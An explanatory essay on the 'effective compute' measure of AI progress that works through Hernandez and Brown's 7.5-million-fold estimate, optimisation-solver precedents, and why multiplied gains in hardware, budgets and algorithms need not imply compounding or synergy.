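# Effective compute: why AI gains already multiply, and what compounding could add

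## What effective compute is and where the formula came from

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, adjusted for how efficiently the training method uses it. Researchers use it to put bigger training runs and better training methods on one scale. If a new run performs ten times as many operations as an old one, and its method needs only a quarter of the operations to get the same result, the new run has forty times the effective compute of the old one.

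Training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, means running it on examples and changing those numbers to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, shows how to count them for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Passing one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-add steps, each of which is two operations. Computing the corrections as well brings the total to about three times that of the first pass. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so training took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Amodei and Hernandez checked this against the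 two graphics chips that trained AlexNet for five to six days. Assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, they got almost the same number. For other models, they hoped to be right within a factor of two or three.

The formula for effective compute has three factors:

E = H × S × A

S is the dollars spent on computation for the run. H is hardware price-performance in FLOP per dollar, so H × S is the run's actual training compute in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the newer method reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance as a reference method. A has no unit, so E is also in FLOP, specifically the FLOP the reference method would need to match the run's performance. With invented numbers, $1 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar buys 10^24 FLOP, and a method four times as efficient as the reference gives an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

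The dollars in S have to cover more than chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts server components at 15–22% of the cost of developing a frontier model, the network that links the machines at 9–13% and energy at 2–6%. If these items are left out of S, they have to be left out of H too, or the product won't match the operations the run performed.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe the same chain more generally in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. One function turns dollars into operations, and a second turns operations into performance. The chain reduces to a simple product only if operations rise in proportion to dollars and a better method has the same effect as multiplying operations by a fixed factor.

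That second condition draws on the finding that a model's error falls as a power of its training compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a study by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues that found this for language models over several orders of magnitude of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a more detailed version, L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β. Here L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, L₀ is a floor that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D. If a developer raises N and D together so that both error terms shrink at the same rate, the removable part of the error follows L − L₀ = k/C^γ, where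 k is another constant and γ = αβ/(α + β). With γ at 0.1, ten times the compute leaves 79% of the removable error, and another factor of ten leaves 79% of that. A method with an algorithmic efficiency of A changes the expression to k/(A × C)^γ, so a method ten times as efficient lowers the error as much as ten times the compute.

### The 7.5 million figure

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, both then at OpenAI, set out to measure algorithmic progress separately from the growth of training runs. Researchers usually report a new method's higher score, regardless of how much compute it took. Hernandez and Brown instead fixed the score and measured how the compute needed to reach it had changed. They used AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which meant that the right label had to be among a network's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained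 open-source versions of later networks with little tuning and counted how many passes through the 1.28 million training images each one needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet's developers supplied the figure for that network, the most recent one.

AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training data at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, matched AlexNet's score with 4 passes at 0.39 billion. That is 44 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months for seven years. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. The 16-month trend includes only the network that needed the least compute at each date. Some later networks, such as VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, used more compute than AlexNet to reach the same score.

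The 44-fold figure depends partly on how the gain was measured. AlexNet had reached 78.8%, almost its final score, after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule by which the later networks take smaller and smaller learning steps, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But the pace was nearly the same when the target was ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, as the compute needed to match it halved every 17 months. In machine translation, efficiency rose much faster, 61-fold in three years.

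The convention for counting operations matters less. OpenAI's 2018 count for AlexNet was 5.4 teraflop/s-days (one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day), while its public summary of the 2020 study lists 3.1. Most of the difference seems to come from whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two. Since A is a ratio, the choice cancels as long as both networks are counted the same way.

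Hernandez and Brown calculated the growth in effective compute by multiplying the efficiency gain by the growth in actual compute, which they took from the 2018 analysis. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go. For the efficiency gain up to 2018, they used the 25-fold figure for the network ShuffleNet, because EfficientNet came out a year later. Together, these gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

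They split the 300,000 further, into Moore's law and a remainder for money and parallel computing. A doubling every two years gives a factor of 8 over six years, which leaves about 37,500 for the remainder. In the formula's terms, H rose about 8-fold, S about 37,500-fold and A 25-fold. This split is rough, because the remainder also reflects researchers' growing skill at making many chips work on one model, without which a bigger budget would have bought little. Amodei and Hernandez had described the same split in words two years earlier. They wrote that better chips for the money explained part of the growth, and that the main cause was researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

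When Hernandez and Brown say that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold, they are comparing the compute needed to train the models of 2018 with the compute needed to scale up the methods of 2012 until they performed as well. By scaling up, they mean adding compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first thought of asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer.

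The version Hernandez and Brown kept is also untested, because no one has trained a 2012 network with millions of times AlexNet's compute to see whether it would catch up. The 25-fold efficiency gain comes from image classifiers at AlexNet's modest scale, while the 300,000-fold growth in compute ends with a Go program. Hernandez and Brown argue that the two trends must be "somehow multiplicative", since researchers have more compute and each unit of it does more, but they call the section "more speculative than the rest of the paper". Elsewhere they write that efficiency gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

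They thought 25 was, if anything, too low, because it leaves out the methods that made a capability possible in the first place. Their example is DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. Scaled up to play Go, it could easily have needed a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo to play as well. Nobody ran that experiment, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. It makes 7.5 million an order-of-magnitude illustration rather than a measurement.

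### The precedent of optimisation solvers

Researchers in optimisation had long multiplied hardware gains by algorithmic gains. Companies use optimisation solvers to find, say, the cheapest set of ships and routes that meets every delivery. In a linear program, all the costs and constraints are linear. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities, such as the number of ships, must also be whole numbers, which makes the problem far harder.

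Solvers suit the question well because old versions still run. In late 2007 Robert Bixby, who led the solver company Gurobi, ran twelve successive releases of the solver CPLEX on identical machines, giving each the same 1,892 real-world problems and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) compares each release with the one before it, averages the ratios of their solving times and multiplies the averages together. The result is a speed-up of more than 29,000-fold on the same hardware. Later releases of Gurobi added another factor of 16.2. Hernandez and Brown plotted this record and found that solver speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years, during which Moore's law gave about 1,500-fold. They point out that Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains.

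From 1988 to 2004, algorithms for linear programs became about 3,300 times faster and machines about 1,600 times faster. Bixby multiplied the two to get a combined speedup of 5,280,000 times.

Products like these depend a good deal on how the tester builds them. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which Andrea Lodi directly compared the first and last of Bixby's twelve CPLEX versions on 1,734 mixed-integer problems, with the same time limit for both. He found an average speed-up of 67.9, less than 1/400 of the 29,000 from Bixby's chain. Much of the gap probably comes from the time limit. The oldest version solved only 15% of the problems, and Lodi's average counted a problem that would have taken it a year as 30,000 seconds. Bixby's chain avoids some of this because at each link he counted only problems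 that at least one of the two versions could solve. So 67.9 is too low, but it is harder to say whether 29,000 is right, because the old version would take too long to finish.

Koch and colleagues then did their own comparison for 2001 to 2020, measuring hardware and software gains separately. An old CPLEX version ran about 20 times faster on a modern processor than on a Pentium III. On the same modern processor, the best solvers of 2020 beat the best of about 2001 by a factor of about 9 on linear programs and about 50 on mixed-integer ones, for combined speedups of about 180 and 1,000. These averages cover only the problems that both generations could solve. Of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day, even on the modern processor.

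They also warn that hardware and algorithms are hard to separate. Old code cannot use several processor cores without a substantial redesign, and much of the new code will not run on old machines. They even see the two working against each other lately, because chips now improve mostly by working on more branches of a search at once, while better algorithms try to leave fewer branches to search. Bixby had taken the optimistic view in 2002, writing that three orders of magnitude from machines and three from algorithms "add up to six".

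### Who took the formula up

In its summary of the 2020 study, OpenAI compared measuring compute to adjusting dollars for inflation before comparing prices across years, because a unit of compute in 2012 was not equal to one in 2019.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used effective compute in 2022 in a longer study of image classifiers. The next year, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson built it into an economic model of how fast AI might advance. He defined it as "software * physical compute" and represented every kind of algorithmic progress as more effective compute per unit of physical compute, so that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Ho and colleagues, who worked mostly at the research institute Epoch, applied the measure to language models. They multiplied a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 by a roughly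 million-fold growth in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. They also caution that no gain from algorithms as large as 22,000-fold appears in their data.

The formula multiplies the gains from better chips, bigger budgets and better methods, so it can produce figures like 7.5 million or 22 billion even if none of these gains affects the others. Figures that large can easily give the impression that the gains have been strengthening one another. What, then, would "compounding" add?

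## Why multiplied gains are added logarithms, and what that already predicts

Compounding would add something only if gains that arrive together came to more, or less, than their product. That is easier to check in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log E = log H + log S + log A

The logarithms here are base 10, so one unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). A doubling is 0.30 OOM and a tripling is 0.48 OOM. Doing both multiplies effective compute by six, which is 0.78 OOM.

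Growth rates follow the same rule. Suppose that over a year H grows by a factor g_H, S by g_S and A by g_A. Effective compute at the end of the year is (g_H × H) × (g_S × S) × (g_A × A), which is g_H × g_S × g_A times what it was at the start. The yearly growth factors therefore multiply, and their logarithms add. If H, S and A all grow at steady rates, each is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Effective compute is then also a straight line, steeper than any of the three but with no upward bend.

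The test for anything beyond this is the interaction, which is the logarithm of the combined gain minus the sum of the logarithms of the separate gains. Suppose one improvement gives a factor of 2 and another gives 3. If the two together give 6, the interaction is zero. If they give 9, it is +0.18 OOM and the improvements reinforce each other. If they give 5, it is −0.08 OOM and they interfere with each other. The test requires measuring each gain alone and both together.

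### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, sets a record, has historical importance or has many users. For algorithmic efficiency, 2.8-fold a year is a reasonable middle figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models, which implies a similar rate of 2.7-fold a year. Multiplying 4.1 by 2.8 gives 11.5-fold growth in effective compute a year, which in logarithms is 0.61 + 0.45 = 1.06 OOM.

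The 4.1 can be split further. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing 4.1 by 1.49 leaves a factor of 2.75, which comes mostly from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Chip performance is measured in operations per second, so running the same chips for twice as long doubles the number of operations. This still belongs to S in the formula, since the run ties up the hardware for twice as long and costs more. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier language-model runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which leaves a factor of a little under 2 for growth in spending on chips.

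This split mixes periods, because the 4.1 covers fourteen years and the 1.49 only 2023 to 2025. Within those three years, performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 49% is also based on peak speeds from specification sheets, and its confidence interval of 36% to 66% puts the remainder between 2.5 and 3.0. The rate is 49% after adjusting for inflation and 45% in current dollars, so the lower figure applies to a budget in current dollars.

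Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) gives newer rates for the largest language models. Since 2020, their training compute has grown 5-fold a year and their training cost 3.5-fold. Multiplying the cost growth by the 1.49 for chips gives 5.2, close to the 5 found by counting compute directly. Company-wide budgets are growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is rising 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, though this covers much more than single training runs.

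The choice of models explains much of the gap between 4.1 and 5. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, Epoch AI found 5.3-fold annual growth over the same 2010 to 2024 period, but 4.2-fold after 2018. For notable language models from June 2017 on, it found 9.5-fold annual growth. Language models started far behind the largest systems in other fields and caught up around 2020. After that, the largest language models grew about 5-fold a year.

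Other sources break the growth down differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5-fold growth in training compute and 2- to 6-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

| Source of the compute rate | Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | OOM per year |
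|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 2.8× | 11.5× | 1.06 |
| Epoch AI, largest language models since 2020 | 5× | 2.8× | 14× | 1.15 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3.75× | 3× | 11.25× | 1.05 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5× | 2–6× | 10–30× | 1.0–1.5 |

All four rows are plain products, so a higher total only reflects higher inputs. The differences still matter, because growing 30-fold a year instead of 11.5-fold adds about two orders of magnitude over five years. Efficiency is the least certain input. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same capability with less and less compute, and finds yearly savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. It describes its method as quite unreliable.

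Growth in training compute of 4- to 5-fold a year roughly matches the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in May 2020. Growth of 4-fold a year from there predicts 1 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and 5-fold predicts 3 × 10^25. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

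Epoch AI has also split the growth of training compute into chip speed, number of chips and training time, which rose 1.41-fold, 1.69-fold and 1.53-fold a year. These multiply to 3.65, but training compute itself grew 4.17-fold a year. The gap of 0.06 OOM arises because many models lack one of the three figures, so each trend comes from a somewhat different set of models. It can't be a positive interaction, because the three quantities multiply to a run's compute almost by definition. When Epoch multiplied the figures within each model that had all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, and the difference from 4.17 was not statistically significant. An apparent interaction of this size in messier data would also be suspect.

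Adding logarithms also shows what happens if one source of growth stops. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and that frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length, combined yearly growth would fall from 11.5-fold to 8.2-fold, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

### Releasing several gains at once

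An overhang is a gain that is available but not yet in use. Suppose a lab has three. It could move to chips with 3 times the performance per dollar, raise its budget 5-fold and adopt training methods 4 times as efficient. Doing all three multiplies its effective compute by 60, which is 0.48 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.78 OOM. At the trend rate of 1.06 OOM a year, that is about 1.7 years of ordinary progress. The other rates in the table give 1.2 to 1.8 years.

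The lab ends up with the same effective compute whatever order it makes the changes in. If it changes chips first, then budget, then methods, its effective compute goes from 1 to 3 to 15 to 60. In the opposite order it goes from 1 to 4 to 20 to 60. It also reaches 60 whether it spreads the changes over two years or makes them all in one month. In the one-month case, it grows at about 20 times the usual monthly pace. Growth measured over that month alone would look like an explosion, but the pace would fall back the month after, because the lab can use up each overhang only once.

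It also matters how the overhangs arose. A lab that had fallen behind because it kept using old chips and old methods would only be catching up, and a 60-fold gain might just put it back on the trend. The whole field may have done something similar. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that AI experiments before about 2018 were small compared with the compute developers could have used. Once developers saw that scale improved results, they quickly began using the compute already available to them. Past roughly 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. If that is right, the fast growth before 2018 did not require the factors to reinforce each other.

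If the three changes truly interacted, their combined gain would differ from the 60× that multiplication predicts. A combined gain of 90×, for example, would mean an interaction of +0.18 OOM, equal to about two months of the trend. Multiplication alone would account for the other 1.7 years.

### How a product comes to look like synergy

Percentages make the combined figure look stranger than it is. A factor of 3 is a 200% gain, a factor of 5 is 400% and a factor of 4 is 300%. Those add up to 900%, but the combined gain is 5,900%. It is tempting to think that the other 5,000% must come from the gains boosting one another. Writing each factor as 1 plus its gain shows where it comes from:

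(1 + 2) × (1 + 4) × (1 + 3) = 1 + (2 + 4 + 3) + (8 + 6 + 12) + 24 = 60

The 1 is the lab's starting effective compute, and the 9 is the sum of the separate gains. The remaining 50 is cross-terms, which appear because each gain also applies to what the others added. For example, more efficient methods make better use of both the original operations and the extra ones the bigger budget bought. When the gains are small, the cross-terms nearly vanish. Gains of 3%, 5% and 4% sum to 12% and multiply to 12.5%. AI's yearly gains are in the hundreds of percent, so the cross-terms make up most of the total.

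Dividing the credit is confusing for the same reason. The new chips add 2 to the lab's effective compute if they come first, taking it from 1 to 3, but 40 if they come last, taking it from 20 to 60. In logarithms, the chips account for 27% of the gain, the budget for 39% and the methods for 34%, whatever the order.

This remedy stops working when the outcome is a test score, because scores don't rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the share of an image classifier's accuracy gain attributed to compute depended on whether they changed compute, data or algorithms first. They therefore averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. For the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger and later classifier, this method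 attributed 43.7% of the improvement to algorithms, 44.4% to compute and 11.9% to data.

Some public claims make an ordinary product sound like something more. In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues write that "all three effects compound each other" and then calculate 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. The separate logarithms are 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48, and their sum is the logarithm of 11.25, so the interaction is zero. "Compound" here means "multiply", as the main text makes clear, but a reader of the footnote alone could easily think otherwise. Genewein and colleagues separately discuss the possibility that AI could speed up AI research, which would add a gain beyond this product.

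Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a looser claim in April 2025, which Laptop Mag's *Microsoft CEO brags, AI model performance is "doubling every 6 months"* (2025) quotes. He credited "multiple compounding S curves in pre-training, inference time, and systems design" with doubling model performance every six months. An S curve is progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Doubling every six months is a factor of 4 a year, or 0.60 OOM, and three separate curves that each improved by 59% a year would multiply to about the same factor. Nadella gave no rates for the individual curves in the quoted passage, so we can't calculate an interaction between them, but his figure doesn't require one.

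The third claim is mathematical. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an online post, argues that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown faster than exponentially since 1900, with a doubling time that is now under a year and still shrinking. It projects roughly a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, compared with about 10-fold on a steady exponential trend. In a comment below the post, the author writes that a super-exponential trend comes easily from "an (economic) exponential trend inside a (technological) exponential trend".

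If "inside" means that the two trends run side by side, this is wrong. Suppose chips double in speed every two years while the price of a chip halves every four. Performance per dollar then doubles every 16 months, which is faster than either trend, but the doubling time stays constant for as long as both trends last. If "inside" means that the exponent itself grows exponentially, the trend does bend upwards, but then the growth rate has to rise over time, and two steady trends can't cause that. The author adds that the economic trend is probably super-exponential by itself. That would be enough to bend the combined trend upwards, but it is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

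Recent evidence mostly points against the super-exponential trend. One commenter on the post, a former chip designer, calculated that successive 100-fold improvements in computing per dollar took six years, then nine, then eleven. Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year means a doubling every 1.7 years, or about 16-fold in seven years. Three years of data can't settle a question about a century, but they are much closer to the post's steady trend than to its super-exponential one.

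### Gains that move together

Gains can also rise and fall together without changing one another's effect. The money that pays for chips also pays for researchers, so a well-funded lab is likely to have both more compute and better methods. The number of people working at AI labs has grown roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared, according to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, while spending on compute has risen sharply. This correlation makes large gains in several factors more likely to occur together. It is easy to confuse with interaction, which changes how much effective compute those gains produce when they do.

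Suppose a forecaster is unsure how much each of the three factors will grow over the next few years, and each one's logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, so an error of a factor of two in either direction would be unremarkable. If the three errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is √(3 × 0.3²) = 0.52 OOM. If the errors always move together, their standard deviations add, giving 0.9 OOM. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair gives 0.73 OOM.

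If forecast errors are bell-shaped, the chance that effective compute ends up more than ten times its median forecast is 2.7% when the errors in the factors are independent and 13%, about five times as high, when they move together. The chance of ending up below a tenth of the median rises just as much. Effective compute is still exactly H × S × A in every case. Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the separate rates leads to "compounding uncertainty" about the total. The size of that uncertainty depends heavily on whether the errors move together.

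Correlation between the factors can also mislead someone who works with averages. A few very large outcomes pull an average up, so the mean of effective compute in this example is about 2 times the median when the factors are independent and 8.6 times when they move together. The product of the three separate means is about 2 times the median in both cases. If the factors move together, an analyst who multiplied the average gains in hardware, spending and methods across many labs would find that the average gain in effective compute was about four times that product. This would look like strong synergy even if the interaction were zero in every lab. The comparison has to use gains from the same lab or, better, from the same model trained with and without each change.

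### What a 60-fold gain buys

A model's performance improves much more slowly than its effective compute grows. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a model to 124 image classifiers and found that the part of the error that compute can reduce falls as effective compute to the power 0.154. A 60-fold gain therefore cuts this error by a factor of 60^0.154, or about 1.9. Their interval for the exponent, 0.075 to 0.229, gives a cut of 1.4-fold to 2.5-fold. A separate term covers the error caused by limited data, which extra compute doesn't reduce.

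These are image classifiers from 2022 and earlier, so the exponent may not carry over to today's language models. The general shape has held up better, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits the same kind of curve, a power law above a fixed floor, to language models.

Overall measures of capability also tend to rise steadily while inputs multiply. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had been gaining 6 points a year. Genewein and colleagues leave open how this will continue. Exponential growth in compute gives steady progress if each further step in ability takes several times more effective compute than the last, but exponential progress if ability rises in proportion to effective compute.

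A pass-or-fail test can make the same slow improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a mistake on any step means failure, and a model makes a mistake on 10% of steps. If mistakes on different steps are independent, the model completes the task 0.5% of the time. Suppose also that the error rate per step is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to the same 0.154 power. The independence of mistakes and this scaling are both simplifications.

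| Effective compute | Years on the 1.06 OOM trend | Error per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 1.7 | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| 3,600 | 3.4 | 2.8% | 24% |
| 216,000 | 5.0 | 1.5% | 47% |

The error per step falls by the same factor in each row, but the share of completed tasks stays near zero and then climbs. If the lab in the earlier example released its three gains in one month, its score would rise from one task in 200 to one in 15, and the jump would look like proof that the gains had reinforced one another.

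The three gains do not interact in effective compute, but they appear to interact in the score, and the direction depends on whether the analyst counts points or ratios. The chips alone would raise the score from 0.5% to 1.2%, the budget alone to 1.7% and the methods alone to 1.5%. These increases add up to 2.9 percentage points, but the three gains together add 6.0, so they seem to reinforce one another. In ratios, the separate gains multiply the score by about 2.4, 3.3 and 2.9, which makes nearly 23, but together they multiply it by less than 13, so they seem to interfere with one another.

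Researchers disagree about what such jumps mean. One view is that they come from the scoring, and that a test giving credit for each correct step would show steady improvement across the same models. Hernandez and Brown made a related point, that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes nearly all the errors and the second removes fewer than half.

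The other view is that people often care about the threshold itself. One false step invalidates a proof, and a model that completes a job one time in 15 may be worth paying for when one that completes it one time in 200 is not. Some gains may also bring abilities that the old method wouldn't have reached at any practical scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that algorithmic advances can "enable qualitatively new capabilities" as well as save compute.

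Both views can be right about different jumps, and measuring the error per step helps tell them apart. If that error falls smoothly while the pass rate jumps, ordinary growth in effective compute is enough to explain the jump. If the error also drops suddenly, the power law has broken down at that point, which Genewein and colleagues note sometimes happens with simple scaling laws. Only then is it worth asking whether the gains interacted, and answering that would still take separate runs with each gain alone.

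## Which parts of the formula are true by definition and which are assumed

Comparing runs with and without each gain can reveal an interaction only where the formula is not true by definition, and parts of it are. Dollars spent (S) times operations per dollar (H) equals the number of operations by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. Doubling the budget may bring a bulk discount, or it may waste money because a bigger cluster is harder to keep busy. Either way, H changes, and H × S still equals the number of operations.

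Multiplying by A also holds by definition, but only at the point where somebody measured A. Multiplying EfficientNet-b0's compute by 44 gives AlexNet's compute because Hernandez and Brown got the 44 by dividing AlexNet's compute by EfficientNet-b0's. The multiplication becomes an empirical claim only when someone applies the same 44 to a larger run.

With invented numbers, suppose that a new method using 10^22 FLOP performs as well as an old method using 4 × 10^22, so that A is 4. Four possible runs then have these amounts of effective compute:

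| Actual compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 4 × 10^23, if A is still 4 |

The old method's effective compute equals its actual compute because the old method is the reference. The 4 × 10^22 comes from the measurement. The 4 × 10^23 is a prediction and the only entry that could turn out to be wrong.

### The compute-equivalent gain function

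*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the assumption precise with a function f(C). If the old method reaches a level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches the same level with C/f(C). In the example, f(4 × 10^22) = 4. An ordinary efficiency figure is the value of this function at a single C.

Effective compute follows from the function. Suppose that a run with the new method uses T FLOP. Its effective compute E is the amount the old method would have needed, so E/f(E) = T. In logarithms:

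log E = log T + log f(E)

If f equals A everywhere, the last term is the constant log A, and ten times the compute adds exactly one OOM with either method. If f varies, raising T also changes f(E), so compute and method interact at least at some scales. For example, if f in the example grew by a factor of 1.26 (0.1 OOM) for every tenfold increase in C, solving the equation for T = 10^23 would give 5.2 × 10^23 instead of 4 × 10^23, an interaction of +0.11 OOM.

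The same condition can be seen on a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute. Each method has a curve, and the horizontal distance between the curves at a given performance is log f. If f is constant, the new curve is the old one shifted to the left. For the power law k/C^γ, this means that the two methods can have different values of k but must have the same exponent γ. If the exponents differ, the curves spread apart in one direction and cross in the other, as they seem to do for at least one major change of method in language models.

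### How the assumption gets into the estimates

Researchers rarely have runs of both methods at the same scale, so they usually infer A from the gains that compute doesn't explain. They take an index of capability that would rise in proportion to compute if methods didn't change, divide it by compute, and call the quotient A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual in economics, which is the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't account for.

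The same paper describes this model as misspecified and offers an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. Dividing by T gives min(A, T), which equals T as long as T is smaller than A. In that case, an analyst would report that algorithmic efficiency was growing as fast as compute, even if nobody had improved a method in years.

Ho and colleagues assumed a constant f from the start. They multiplied each language model's parameters N and training data D by factors that grow exponentially with its publication date:

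N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ a reference year, and α′ and β′ the yearly rates of progress. N_eff and D_eff then replace N and D in the error law, whose exponents stay the same for every date and type of network. Models from the same month therefore get the same efficiency whatever their size or design, even if one is an LSTM (an older network that reads text one word at a time) and the other a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models).

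They tested the alternative in three of the roughly 90 versions they fitted, using other kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time. Their preferred version predicted models left out of the fit slightly better, explaining about 91% of the variation, compared with 88% to 91% for the alternatives. With their data, one can hardly distinguish curves that move sideways from curves that tilt.

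### Dividing by a small number

The growth rate comes from dividing one fitted coefficient by another. For data, the fit gives an improvement of 0.036 per year when the amount of data is fixed, and 0.040 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of that amount. The ratio is 0.90, so effective data grows by a factor of e^0.90, or 2.5, a year. The same ratio for parameters is only 0.004/0.068, or 0.06. The two ratios sum to 0.96, which gives 2.6-fold growth a year, close to the 2.7-fold implied by the headline halving time of 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval on that halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to growth of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year.

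Because the divisor is so small, a modest error in it changes the answer a lot. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how such an error could arise. The model assumes that every lab has the same methods in a given year. In reality, some labs have better methods than others, and they choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work, for example in small experiments. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data and understates algorithmic progress. If labs with good methods use less data because they can stay ahead without it, the fit overstates algorithmic progress.

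Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much labs differ, which he had to assume.

He compared exponents for a hint about which case is real. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent on data is around 0.37, about nine times the fitted 0.040. On a first pass, this suggests the estimate of algorithmic progress is about nine times too high.

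The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so it divides the logarithm of the gain. Effective data would grow 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If the same correction applied to the whole 22,000-fold gain, about 3-fold would remain. Dividing 22,000 itself by nine is an easy mistake that gives about 2,400 and greatly understates the correction.

The full correction is probably too strong. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues note that about 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where two rival scaling laws with very different exponents look much alike. A gain of only 3-fold in nine years would also be hard to reconcile with the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured in machine translation over three years.

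*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does the same kind of division with benchmark scores. It puts 179 models on one capability scale and assumes that capability equals k × log F + b, where F is a model's training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the method. It estimates k from only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models within a generation share a method. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by the average k of 0.168 gives 1.77, so better methods were worth about a 6-fold (e^1.77) increase in training compute each year.

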